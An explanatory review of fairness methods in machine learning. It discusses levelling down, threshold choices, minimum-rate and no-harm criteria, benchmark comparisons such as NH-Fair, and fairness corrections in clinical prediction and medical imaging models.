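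Their explanation is that a large network fits its training images almost perfectly, so its error rates on them are close to zero in every group and a constraint on the training data has nothing to correct. The gap between groups appears only on new images, where it depends on how well the network generalises. A method that doesn't use images held back from training can't target the group that needs help, but it can still shrink the gap by making the network worse for everybody.

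In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out that coin tosses would do the same. If the hospital replaced half of its decisions with coin tosses, A's true positive rate would fall from 85.7% to 67.9% and B's from 60% to 55%. The gap would halve, and a developer who reported only the gap could present this as an improvement. Ferrante and Echeveste recommend reporting every group's performance and describe levelling down as an unsolved problem.

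Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy for the worst-performing group by training on additional synthetic images. With 10,000 original images, it rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, which is worse by the standard fairness measure.

Levelling down has also happened in a deployed system. After a legal settlement over discrimination, Meta changed how it delivers adverts so that an advert's audience would better match the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities, a drop that the settlement had no condition to prevent.

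Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. When a county in Oregon faced a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, it stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts ruled, which put pressure on the state to extend the right. Removing an unfair advantage can also make sense when people compete for something scarce, such as funding for college sports. Neither reason applies well to cancer screening, because missing a tumour in one patient doesn't help doctors find one in another. The argument is less clear-cut when a hospital has a fixed number of follow-up tests, since testing one patient then leaves one fewer test for others.

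### How models become over-cautious

A model can also flag too many people because its developers set too high a penalty for missed cases. If a missed case is as harmful as w false alarms, the best threshold is 1/(1 + w).

Suppose the true value of w in the hospital is 3, but the developers set it to 10. The threshold falls from 25% to 9%, so the hospital flags all 2,000 patients. Measured with the true value, total harm rises from 670 to 1,450. Chatbot developers make a similar choice when they decide how heavily to penalise harmful answers compared with needless refusals.

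A model can meet fairness criteria even if it misses every case or flags every healthy person. A model that flags everybody has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% in every group, so it meets equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity. A model that flags nobody also meets all three. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) note in *OxEnsemble* that when fewer than a tenth of a group's members are ill, flagging nobody looks accurate, although it misses every sick patient.

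Training data with too many sick patients have much the same effect as a heavy penalty. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models on records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant, and on three versions of the data rebalanced so that half the tumours were malignant. All the models had an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on rebalanced data overestimated the log-odds of cancer by 1.3 to 1.5. A woman with a true risk of 10% would get a score of around 30%. Using these models to choose whom to treat, with a threshold of 30% or higher, would do more harm than treating nobody.

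Rebalancing appeared to help at the default threshold of 50%, where sensitivity rose from about 30% to around 70%. But lowering the threshold on the original model to 19% had a similar effect and left the risk estimates unchanged. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular rebalancing technique, warns that recalibrating a model after rebalancing doesn't always correct its risk estimates. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a measure of calibration, so errors in those estimates could have gone unnoticed.

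Developers also can't measure error rates precisely in small groups. If a model's true rate of finding sick patients is 60% in both groups, and the hospital checks it on 35 sick patients from A and 20 from B, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more in nearly half of such checks. The hospital might then correct a difference that doesn't exist. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that estimates for minority subgroups can be this unstable even when the whole dataset is large. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, even a very large disparity may not be statistically conclusive if a subgroup has only a few members.

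Allowing for this uncertainty leads to more false alarms. Rystrøm and colleagues calculate what true positive rate developers should aim for on validation data, the records they use to tune a model, if they want a rate of at least k on new test data:

k + z × √[k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n)].

Here m and n are the numbers of the group's sick patients in the validation and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 50 sick patients in each, developers who want a 70% rate have to aim for 85%. In the hospital, raising B's rate to 70% would cause 180 extra false alarms, and raising it to 85% would cause 450.

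Removing information about group membership can cause both kinds of error. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race out of their diabetes model, it underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed screening they could expect to benefit from, while about 9% of white patients would have been screened even though the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

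Some developers of medical imaging models go further and try to remove all information about group membership from the network's internal representation of an image. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that this creates new gaps in error rates when base rates differ. The hospital example has the same problem under demographic parity. Flagging 20% of each group lowers A's true positive rate to 34.3% and leaves B's at 60%, so the gap is the same size as before but now favours B.

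*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) cites a proof that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For the hospital, the error rates would therefore add up to at least 15 percentage points, even with a test that could otherwise identify every sick patient.

A more careful version removes group differences separately among sick patients and among healthy ones. In the experiments in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, this version came close to equalised odds but risked worsening performance for the best-performing groups. According to the paper, most well-known methods fail to remove group information accurately, so their earlier benefits may have had another cause.

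### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate in every group, such as a true positive rate of at least 70%, instead of equal rates. Lowering one group's rate does not help another group reach the minimum, so developers no longer have a reason to do it.

In the hospital, the effect of a floor on true positive rates depends on how high it is. A floor of 60% changes nothing because the baseline already meets it. With a floor of 70%, the hospital flags 200 of B's low scorers, which finds 20 more sick people but raises 180 more false alarms, and accuracy falls to 71.5%. A floor of 85.7% brings back the over-flagging solution and its 463 extra false alarms. The floor therefore protects sick patients in A, but healthy patients in B need a separate limit on false positives.

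Mittelstadt and colleagues tested floors, or minimum rates, on US census data, in which a model predicted high incomes for women less often than for men. A floor raised the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the men's, but it reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. They measured this on the training data, so the rates could differ for new people.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the right floor must be chosen case by case. Their method trains 21 classifiers that share one image network, tunes each to meet the floor on images that classifier was not trained on, and takes a majority vote. To compare methods without picking a floor, they averaged each method's best accuracy at floors from 50% to 100%. On a dataset of skin conditions, their method scored 67.7%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0% and the unconstrained baseline 51.3%. The accuracy lost by imposing a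 floor thus depends partly on how well a method uses scarce data.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error rate of its worst-performing group. At the hospital, that group is A, with an error rate of 25%, and no rule based on the current score can lower that rate. The baseline is therefore already optimal by this standard, and the hospital has no reason to miss more of A's cases. However, a rule that raised B's error rate from 16% to 25% would be equally good by the same standard. The hospital would have to minimise the second-worst group's errors as well to exclude it.

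The choice of measure also matters. Zietlow and colleagues warn that if the hospital defined the worst-off group by its true positive rate, the best rule would be to flag everybody.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) considers a decision-maker who sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Putting more weight on equality can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, while prioritising the worst-off group more never lowers the rate for any group.

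A single model used for all groups can still improve predictions for one group while worsening them for another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. One established approach minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is how much larger a group's error is than under the best model for that group. Measured from a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone, this approach achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, for whom it was worse than the baseline.

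Han and colleagues instead maximise the smallest share of its possible improvement that any group receives, which gave both groups 57%. They prove that their method never leaves a group worse off than the simple baseline, but a group could still do worse than under an ordinary unconstrained model.

### No-harm conditions

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which no group's error rate may exceed its rate under the unconstrained baseline. In the hospital, this condition rules out both solutions. Lowering A's true positive rate raises A's error rate from 25% to 28%, and raising B's true positive rate raises B's error rate from 16% to 57%. The baseline already makes as few errors as possible in each group, so the condition also rules out every other correction, and the 25.7-point gap remains.

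A no-harm condition prevents over-flagging only if its measure of harm includes false alarms. If the hospital counted only missed cases as harm, the over-flagging solution would meet the condition.

Separate models for each group can help if a single model is a compromise between them. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) combines a shared representation with a classifier for each group and requires every group to do at least as well as under the baseline. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) lets an algorithm define the groups and aims for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with either a single model for everyone or another group's classifier.

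The hospital's score is already calibrated in each group, so separate models based on the same score would change nothing, but a new blood test could help. Suppose it picked out 100 of B's low scorers, 60 of whom were sick. Flagging all 100 would find 60 more sick people and add 40 false alarms. B's true positive rate would rise to 90% and its error rate would fall from 16% to 14%, with no change for anyone in A.

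## How much accuracy is lost in benchmark tests?

The proofs establish when a fairness constraint must reduce accuracy, but measuring the loss requires tests on real data. A benchmark runs many methods on the same datasets and compares each with an unconstrained baseline. Published results range from small gains in accuracy to losses of more than ten percentage points, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up the comparison.

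Three of the comparisons below use tabular data, with one row per person. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used mainly American census surveys. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, used five datasets popular in fairness research, and Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026), in *FAIR-CARE*, used health records. For images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* introduced the NH-Fair benchmark in February 2026.

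| | Data | Methods | Tuning | Fairness measure | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | 6 tabular datasets, 49,000 to 2.3 million records | 4 unconstrained models and 16 pairings with fairness methods | 50 settings per method and dataset | Equalised odds | Overall accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 tabular datasets, 44 tasks | 8 | Settings from earlier studies | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, average gap in error rates | Rates in each group, overall accuracy, F1 |
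| Criscuolo and colleagues | 7 health datasets, 677 to 73,450 records | 12, with 6 types of model | Fixed model settings | 11 measures, each with a tolerance of 0.15 | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| NH-Fair | 7 image datasets, 10,000 to 200,000 images | 13 | 100 to 200 searches per method and dataset | Accuracy gap, worst group's accuracy, demographic parity, equalised odds | Accuracy, or AUROC for skin cancer |

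Precision is another name for positive predictive value, recall for the true positive rate, and F1 combines the two.

### Thresholds on a strong model

Cruz and Hardt asked whether newer methods improve on the group-specific thresholds that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. They found two common flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had built the methods on different underlying models, so a method could look good because its model was better. The researchers had also required thresholds to meet equalised odds exactly, while allowing other methods to meet it only approximately.

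Cruz and Hardt separate a fairness method from its underlying model through what they call "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness and choose the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring the fairness constraint. The result is an unconstrained version of the same model, which they can compare directly with other unconstrained models. They also wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap between groups, so they can compare every method at the same gap.

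Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five census datasets, picked the most accurate one after unprocessing, and adjusted its thresholds to reach different levels of equalised odds. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others, within the margin of error. On three of the five datasets, the model they picked came from a fairness method. They suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since some fairness methods take far longer to train.

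The result depends on scores that are close to people's true risks. Modern methods can probably produce such scores for large tabular datasets, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

Comparing different base models can exaggerate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In *TabTune* (2025), a comparison of large pretrained models for tabular data, the model closest to demographic parity, with a gap below 2 percentage points, was 69% to 73% accurate, while two others reached 87% to 88%. *TabTune* describes this as a fundamental trade-off, but the difference of 14 points or more is between separate models, so it does not measure how much accuracy one model would lose under a fairness constraint.

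Some studies found almost no loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied how public agencies allocate limited resources. They found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy across several policy areas, and the finding held for different budgets, periods and group sizes.

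A limited budget may help to explain this. If a programme has 500 places, a fairness adjustment mostly swaps people near the cut-off, whose risks are similar. Replacing someone who has a 42% risk with someone who has a 40% risk loses only 0.02 correct selections on average. But the loss isn't always small when the number of places is fixed, as the Broward County estimates showed.

### Thirteen methods on seven image datasets

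NH-Fair covers four datasets of people, two of skin conditions and one of birds. For each dataset, the researchers trained many unconstrained networks and chose as the baseline the one whose accuracy for the two groups came closest to the best any network had achieved for each group. They then sorted the corrected models into four zones by whether each group's accuracy rose or fell relative to the baseline.

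One method, RandAugment, is a form of data augmentation that applies random changes, such as rotations, to the training images to make them more varied. It uses no information about groups. The table counts test results for RandAugment and for the 12 other methods together.

| Change from the baseline | RandAugment | 12 other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups improve | 7 | 22 |
| Worse-off group improves, better-off group declines | 0 | 9 |
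| Both groups decline | 0 | 39 |
| Better-off group improves, worse-off group declines | 0 | 13 |

The other methods made both groups worse off in 47% of the 83 results and improved both in 27%. These counts include very small changes, many of them within the normal variation between training runs. The counts support the paper's conclusion that specialised methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned baseline, but they don't show that every decline was real.

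GroupDRO is designed to protect the worst-off group by giving more weight in training to groups with larger errors. But the worst group's accuracy was lower than under the baseline on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, it fell from 66.3% to 65.2%.

RandAugment's results look better, but how much better depends on the measure of fairness. The figures below are percentages, except for the two skin datasets, where they are AUROC multiplied by 100. The baseline figure comes first.

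| Dataset: what the model predicts (groups) | Overall | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair (sex) | 86.6 → 86.7 | 83.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| UTKFace: sex (race) | 92.8 → 93.2 | 91.8 → 92.2 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| FairFace: race (sex) | 66.8 → 68.4 | 66.3 → 67.7 | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| Facet: visible face (sex) | 67.6 → 67.8 | 64.3 → 64.9 | 4.3 → 3.8 |
| HAM10000: malignancy (age) | 88.4 → 89.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 4.1 → 5.0 |
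| Fitz17k: malignancy (skin tone) | 89.7 → 91.3 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 2.9 → 2.5 |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 85.6 → 86.1 | 84.2 → 84.5 | 2.9 → 3.1 |

Overall performance rose on every dataset, and the worst group's performance rose on six and stayed level on HAM10000. But the gap between groups narrowed noticeably on only two, Facet and Fitz17k, and both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. This is an improvement in fairness if the goal is to help the worst-off group, but a mixed result if the goal is equal accuracy.

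Methods that directly penalise gaps between groups reduced those gaps but lowered accuracy. GapReg cut the equalised-odds gap on CelebA from 18.1 points to 6.1, while accuracy fell by 1.0 point. MCDP cut the demographic parity gap on the same dataset from 32.8 points to 6.9, and accuracy fell by 6.3 points. On Fitz17k, however, MCDP raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.917 and slightly narrowed both kinds of gap.

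The Waterbirds dataset makes bias mitigation look easier than it is. It contains pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the backgrounds serve as the "groups". OxonFair, which adjusts a model's decisions after training, raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 90.3% and nearly halved the gap between groups. Few methods did nearly as well on the datasets of people. According to the benchmark paper, differences between groups of people are usually subtler than a misleading background.

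### Tuning the baseline

Researchers need to rule out the effects of ordinary training choices before crediting a mitigation method with an improvement. NH-Fair tested several of these choices, including the optimiser, which is the algorithm that adjusts the network's numbers during training. On CelebA, an unconstrained network was 86.1% accurate with a gap of 7.9 points when trained with the optimiser Adam, and 86.6% accurate with a gap of 6.8 points when trained with another, SGD. A researcher who used Adam for the baseline and SGD for the corrected model could therefore report a gain in both accuracy and fairness even if the mitigation method had no effect.

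The optimiser mattered more than batch size (how many images the network processes at once) or network size in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. The choice among trained networks also matters. On HAM10000, the network with the best overall validation score had a gap of 5.3 points between the two groups on the test set. Choosing a network by both groups' scores instead reduced the gap to 4.1 points, with almost the same AUROC and no bias mitigation.

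Even NH-Fair's baseline could have been stronger. The main comparison searched only two optimisers, SGD and Adam, but a separate test included AdamW. On Fitz17k, AdamW alone raised the baseline's AUROC to 0.914 overall and 0.905 for the worst group, slightly above RandAugment's 0.913 and 0.902. Combining augmentation with AdamW might have improved the results further, but NH-Fair did not test that.

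A larger model is not a reliable substitute for tuning. NH-Fair also tested models that answer questions about images, without training them on the benchmark data. In the LLaVA family, the largest version had higher average accuracy than the smallest (70.8% versus 68.2%), but also a larger average gap between groups (7.3 points versus 3.9).

### Who gains and who loses in tabular data

Chen and colleagues found a different pattern from the one in images. They ran eight methods on 32 tasks with a single group attribute, such as predicting income, credit risk or reoffending, and repeated each test 20 times. The methods significantly lowered the share of favourable predictions, such as "good credit", for the privileged group in 52% of the 256 combinations of method and task, and raised it for the unprivileged group in 64%.

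Reweighting had typical effects. On average, it lowered the true positive rate from 70.4% to 64.6% for privileged groups and raised it from 60.5% to 66.1% for unprivileged groups. It also raised the false positive rate for unprivileged groups from 22.9% to 26.7%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off, in contrast to levelling down.

The two benchmarks contrast partly because NH-Fair's zones count correct decisions, while Chen and colleagues count favourable ones. If a lender approves more women who can't repay, women get more favourable decisions and also more wrong ones.

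Chen and colleagues also tried applying a leading method only to the unprivileged group. Compared with applying it to everyone, overall accuracy was similar and the share of favourable decisions was 0.01 higher on average. The unprivileged group kept its gains, and the privileged group lost nothing. A lender may be able to approve a few more loans, but a university with a fixed number of places couldn't use this solution.

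In health data, the loss of accuracy varied widely between methods. Criscuolo and colleagues tested methods on 2,149 records, predicting Alzheimer's disease and measuring fairness between men and women. Without bias mitigation, the model was 83.7% accurate. Optimised pre-processing, which changes the features and labels in the training data, improved most fairness measures but lowered accuracy to 71.4%. Prejudice Remover, which adds a fairness penalty during training, improved several measures and was 82.8% accurate.

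Neither loss is a reliable estimate of how much bias mitigation reduces accuracy. The unconstrained model already met all 11 fairness measures on average, although it met only five when the researchers allowed for variation between test samples. It was also the least accurate of the six models on this task. The two best models reached accuracies between 89.2% and 96.0% on datasets in the same category, so Prejudice Remover's loss would be at least 6 percentage points compared with them, instead of 0.9.

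In another dataset, on hospital readmission among people with diabetes, several models met all 11 measures without mitigation. The most accurate model was right only 61.6% of the time, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common outcome. Criscuolo and colleagues see these models as evidence that strong performance and fairness can go together, but models that have learned so little have few ways to treat groups differently.

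*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that these traditional methods consistently performed better than large language models on real-world tabular data. The language models classified records using prompts whose wording and examples were chosen to reduce bias.

### Why the estimates differ

Besides weak baselines, the size of the gap permitted between groups has a large effect on how much accuracy is lost. In the hospital example, meeting equalised odds exactly lowers accuracy from 79.5% to 73.5%. If the true and false positive rates may each differ by up to 5 percentage points, the best rule is 75.8% accurate. With a tolerance of 15 points, similar to the one in FAIR-CARE, it is 78.6% accurate. The loss is therefore 6.0, 3.7 or 0.9 points, depending on the tolerance, for the same patients and the same score.

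Studies that report AUROC can miss a decline in decision quality. On HAM10000, OxonFair reduced the gaps in both equalised odds and demographic parity to less than 1 point, and AUROC stayed at about 0.88. When base rates differ between groups, only a nearly uninformative rule can come close to satisfying both criteria. OxonFair's decisions must therefore have been much less useful than its AUROC suggests, unless malignancy is about equally common in older and younger patients. The benchmark doesn't report the true positive rates needed to check this.

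Achieving parity also reduces accuracy more when the groups differ more. MCDP's 6.3-point loss on CelebA came from closing most of a 32.8-point gap in the shares flagged. On UTKFace, it reduced a 5.5-point gap to 4.2 points with a loss of 0.3 points. The number of groups matters too. In one of Cruz and Hardt's census datasets, the most accurate model violated equalised odds by 38 points with four racial groups, but by 16 points when they included only the two largest.

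Small test groups make all these estimates less certain. One of the FAIR-CARE datasets has 878 patients with sepsis or a related condition, of whom about 4% died. The researchers split the data into five parts for testing, so each part contains around seven deaths, divided between men and women. A single prediction can therefore change a group's true positive rate by 25 percentage points or more.

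NH-Fair shows that promising results can disappear on new data. A method called DFR improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when tested on the validation images, which the researchers used to select models, but on only two when tested on the test images.

### What benchmarks leave out

These benchmarks train and test models on different parts of the same dataset, so the people in the test resemble those in the training data. A hospital that adopts a model may have older patients or different equipment, and thresholds that equalised error rates in the original data may no longer do so. Testing only on similar people can also hide benefits, because fairness constraints may help a model perform well on a changed population, according to research cited by Cruz and Hardt.

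Benchmark accuracy also measures only how well predictions match the dataset's labels, which may be wrong. Cruz and Hardt excluded the COMPAS dataset because earlier research had found biased measurements and features that leaked information about the outcome. They also criticised a popular German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and doesn't reliably record people's sex. Chen and colleagues used both COMPAS and the German dataset.

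Finally, benchmarks don't measure what happens to people after a prediction is made. Chen and colleagues note that a higher false positive rate can count as a benefit to a group, because its members receive more favourable decisions. In lending, a false positive is a borrower who gets a loan and fails to repay it, and defaulting can leave that person worse off than being refused.

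## What happens to medical prediction and imaging models?

In an early large-scale test on patient records, fairness constraints lowered models' performance on several measures, sometimes for every group at once. In 2021, Stephen Pfohl and colleagues at Stanford University used three large datasets to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days. They trained the models to reduce differences between groups by race, ethnicity, sex and age, under three definitions of fairness. The researchers summarised the results in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022).

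Pfohl and colleagues told policymakers that no technical remedy for unfairness in clinical models avoids a loss of accuracy. That claim is broader than their experiments, which tested methods that shrink differences between groups. Later researchers have corrected clinical models with almost no change in AUROC, but in most of those studies something else got worse, such as calibration, one group's error rates, or results at another hospital.

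The later studies all used past records or images. None gave clinicians a corrected model and measured whether patients did better, so every improvement described below is in prediction.

### Small changes in ranking

Emergency departments could find beds sooner if they knew early which patients would need to be admitted. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted admissions at two Boston hospitals, using records of 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. They corrected the models for groups that combine race, ethnicity and gender, because a model can perform well for women and for Black patients overall but still do badly for Black women.

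One of their methods, multicalibration boosting, adjusts predictions after training. It sorts each group's patients into bands by score and finds bands where the average prediction differs from the actual admission rate by more than one percentage point. It shifts those predictions and repeats the check until no such band remains, ignoring groups that make up less than 0.1% of patients. At Beth Israel, the average calibration error across groups fell from 8.3 to 6.5 percentage points, a cut of 22.3%. At Boston Children's, it fell from 11.1 to 8.0 points. Correcting for race, ethnicity and gender separately reduced the error less, to 7.4 points at Beth Israel and 8.6 at Boston Children's.

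Lett and colleagues sought to reduce missed admissions with a training method that balances overall accuracy against the highest miss rate in any group, so raising other groups' miss rates to match brings no benefit. The average miss rate across groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at Beth Israel and from 10.8% to 10.2% at Boston Children's.

Both methods kept AUROC within 0.01 of the baseline. But at Boston Children's, reducing missed admissions lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64, a loss of 4.5%. This area summarises how often flagged patients are real cases across thresholds. The loss came at high thresholds, where the model flags only the patients it scores highest. It would matter to a hospital that reserves beds for a few near-certain admissions, but much less to one that flags more than half of all eventual admissions.

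The results for the smallest groups are very uncertain. Boston Children's had 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and 11 of them ended in admission. Among the non-Hispanic males in this group, the miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10.3% (P = 0.02), but both 95% confidence intervals run from zero to about 30%. The significance test compared results from 100 random splits of the same records, so it shows that the drop did not depend on one lucky split, but not that it would recur in new patients.

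The label is also questionable because it records whether the hospital admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission. Beth Israel admitted white patients in 39% of their visits and Black patients in 14%. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. But if doctors admitted too few Black patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would underestimate how many needed admission.

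*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) studied 418,968 American men who had their prostates removed. Its main measure was the concordance index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival times. The index is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies first. The study compared the members of each racial group with patients from other groups.

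They tried two corrections, neither of which used race as an input. One penalizes the model when a group's average predicted risk differs from the overall average, which pushes the model towards something like demographic parity. The other adapts GroupDRO, the worst-group method tested in NH-Fair, to survival times. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed survival, in percentage points.

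| | Concordance: baseline | Penalty | GroupDRO | Calibration error: baseline | Penalty | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 | 51.8 | 46.8 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 36.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| Other | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.692 | 37.9 | 44.1 | 29.3 |
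| All patients | 0.694 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 43.7 | 43.7 | 42.7 |

Ranking improved for Black patients, and chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The 95% confidence interval was 0.671 to 0.685 for the baseline and 0.691 to 0.701 for GroupDRO. The overall loss was about 0.005. Calibration also improved greatly for Black patients, but it worsened for Asian patients under both methods and for Hispanic patients under the penalty. Do and colleagues describe calibration for Asian patients as largely preserved, but the error for this group rose by 5 to 7 points and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

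All these calibration errors are very large. The baseline's predicted survival was wrong by 44 points on average. Its Brier score, averaged over time, was 0.287, which is worse than the roughly 0.25 a model would score by giving everyone a 50% chance of being alive at every moment. These models may be able to rank patients, but a doctor could not use their survival probabilities, with or without the correction. The paper also doesn't describe a test set separate from the data used to train the models and decide when to stop training, so the figures may be too favourable for all three models.

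### Calibration overall and by group

Patients often stay in hospital after they are well enough to leave because they are waiting for a place in a care home or for help at home. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) predicted these delays using data from nearly 9 million hospital admissions in Ontario. Only 8.9% of the admissions ended in a delay, but the researchers trained their model on a balanced sample, so its predicted risks were much too high. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.175, while a model that gave every patient a risk of 8.9% would have scored 0.081.

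They corrected this with Platt scaling, which passes every score through the same fitted S-shaped curve. The Brier score fell to 0.069, and the average calibration error fell from 32.3 to 13.8 percentage points. The order of the scores did not change, so the AUROC stayed at 0.822.

Using one curve for everyone also widened relative differences in calibration between groups, especially between men and women and between areas with more and less stable housing. Ghazalbash and colleagues measured these differences as ratios, which can exaggerate the harm. For example, if the errors in two groups fall from 30 and 33 points to 12 and 15, the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.25. Yet the gap is still 3 points, and both groups get much better predictions.

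Applying Platt scaling to everybody together was ordinary recalibration. To mitigate bias, the researchers fitted a separate curve for each group. Grouping people by housing stability worked best. It brought the ratio of calibration errors between women and men to 0.975, where 1 means equality. The ratios for rural residence and housing stability were still between 1.21 and 1.36, outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that the researchers treat as acceptable. Fitting curves by sex almost equalised calibration for men and women but worked less well for housing stability. A hospital using this method therefore has to decide which difference it most wants to reduce.

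### Fewer differences, more errors

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them reminders, transport or counselling. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.689. Its false positive rate was 26.8 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, and its true positive rate was 23.0 points higher.

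The base rates differed much less, with 60% of episodes among Black patients and 53% among white patients ending in early dropout. A weak model probably turns this small difference into a large gap because it gives many people scores close to the threshold, so a small difference in average score moves many members of one group across it.

For this model, reweighting reduced the gap in false positive rates to 3.2 points, constrained training to 4.5 and group-specific thresholds to 1.4. But the group-specific thresholds often worsened both the true and false positive rates for all the groups compared. One likely reason is that matching error rates can require random decisions. Reweighting and constrained training also tended to increase errors for at least one group.

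When Wang and colleagues divided patients by two characteristics at once, such as race and age, the corrections lowered the average false positive rate of their best model and narrowed the gaps between groups. Changing the thresholds did little for their neural network, however, which still had a gap of 19.9 points between Black and white patients. The researchers suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a new threshold to change many decisions.

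A false alarm in this setting means an unnecessary phone call or counselling session, which does the patient little harm but uses staff time. A missed case may mean someone drops out and relapses. Wang and colleagues did not test what would happen in a working clinic, so the effect on either outcome is unknown.

A much smaller study shows how badly a constraint can fail. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) trained models to predict urinary tract infections in young children with fever at a Pittsburgh hospital. They then used constrained training to bring the models closer to equalised odds between Black children and all others. The test set had 387 children, and the reported rates imply that 138 had an infection. A neural network found 73 of these infections before the correction. Afterwards it flagged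 five children, two of whom had an infection.

Accuracy fell from 75% to 64%, the same as the hospital would get by flagging nobody. The other three model types did less badly. Logistic regression found slightly more infections than before, but the share of flagged children who were infected dropped from 66% to 50%. The data covered so few children, all from one hospital, that the exact losses would probably differ elsewhere.

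The same method barely reduced performance in a model of major bleeding among patients taking blood thinners, but the gaps were small to start with, at no more than 7.7 percentage points. Only 2.3% of real patients had a major bleed, yet logistic regression's test accuracy of 68%, precision of 67% and sensitivity of 70% are possible together only if about half the test cases were bleeds. The researchers seem to have rebalanced the test data, so the result is weak evidence that the constraint would be harmless in practice.

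### Demographic shortcuts in medical images

Neural networks can often predict a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray, even when radiologists can't. A network can use these traits as a shortcut to a diagnosis. If older patients in the training data have more heart disease, the network can give a higher score to any X-ray that looks like an older person's, whether or not the heart looks abnormal. This can improve average accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data, but it also tends to produce more false alarms among healthy older patients and more missed cases among sick younger ones.

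Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for shortcuts in thousands of networks trained to detect disease. They froze each network's features and trained a simple model to predict the patient's group from them. The more accurate this prediction was, the larger the gap in error rates between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that judge whether an X-ray is free of disease, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect a collapsed lung. Some error gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

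This does not prove that the networks used the shortcut. Yang and colleagues point out that a network can contain information about a patient's group without relying on it. Some of that information may be medically useful, as sex is in predicting breast cancer.

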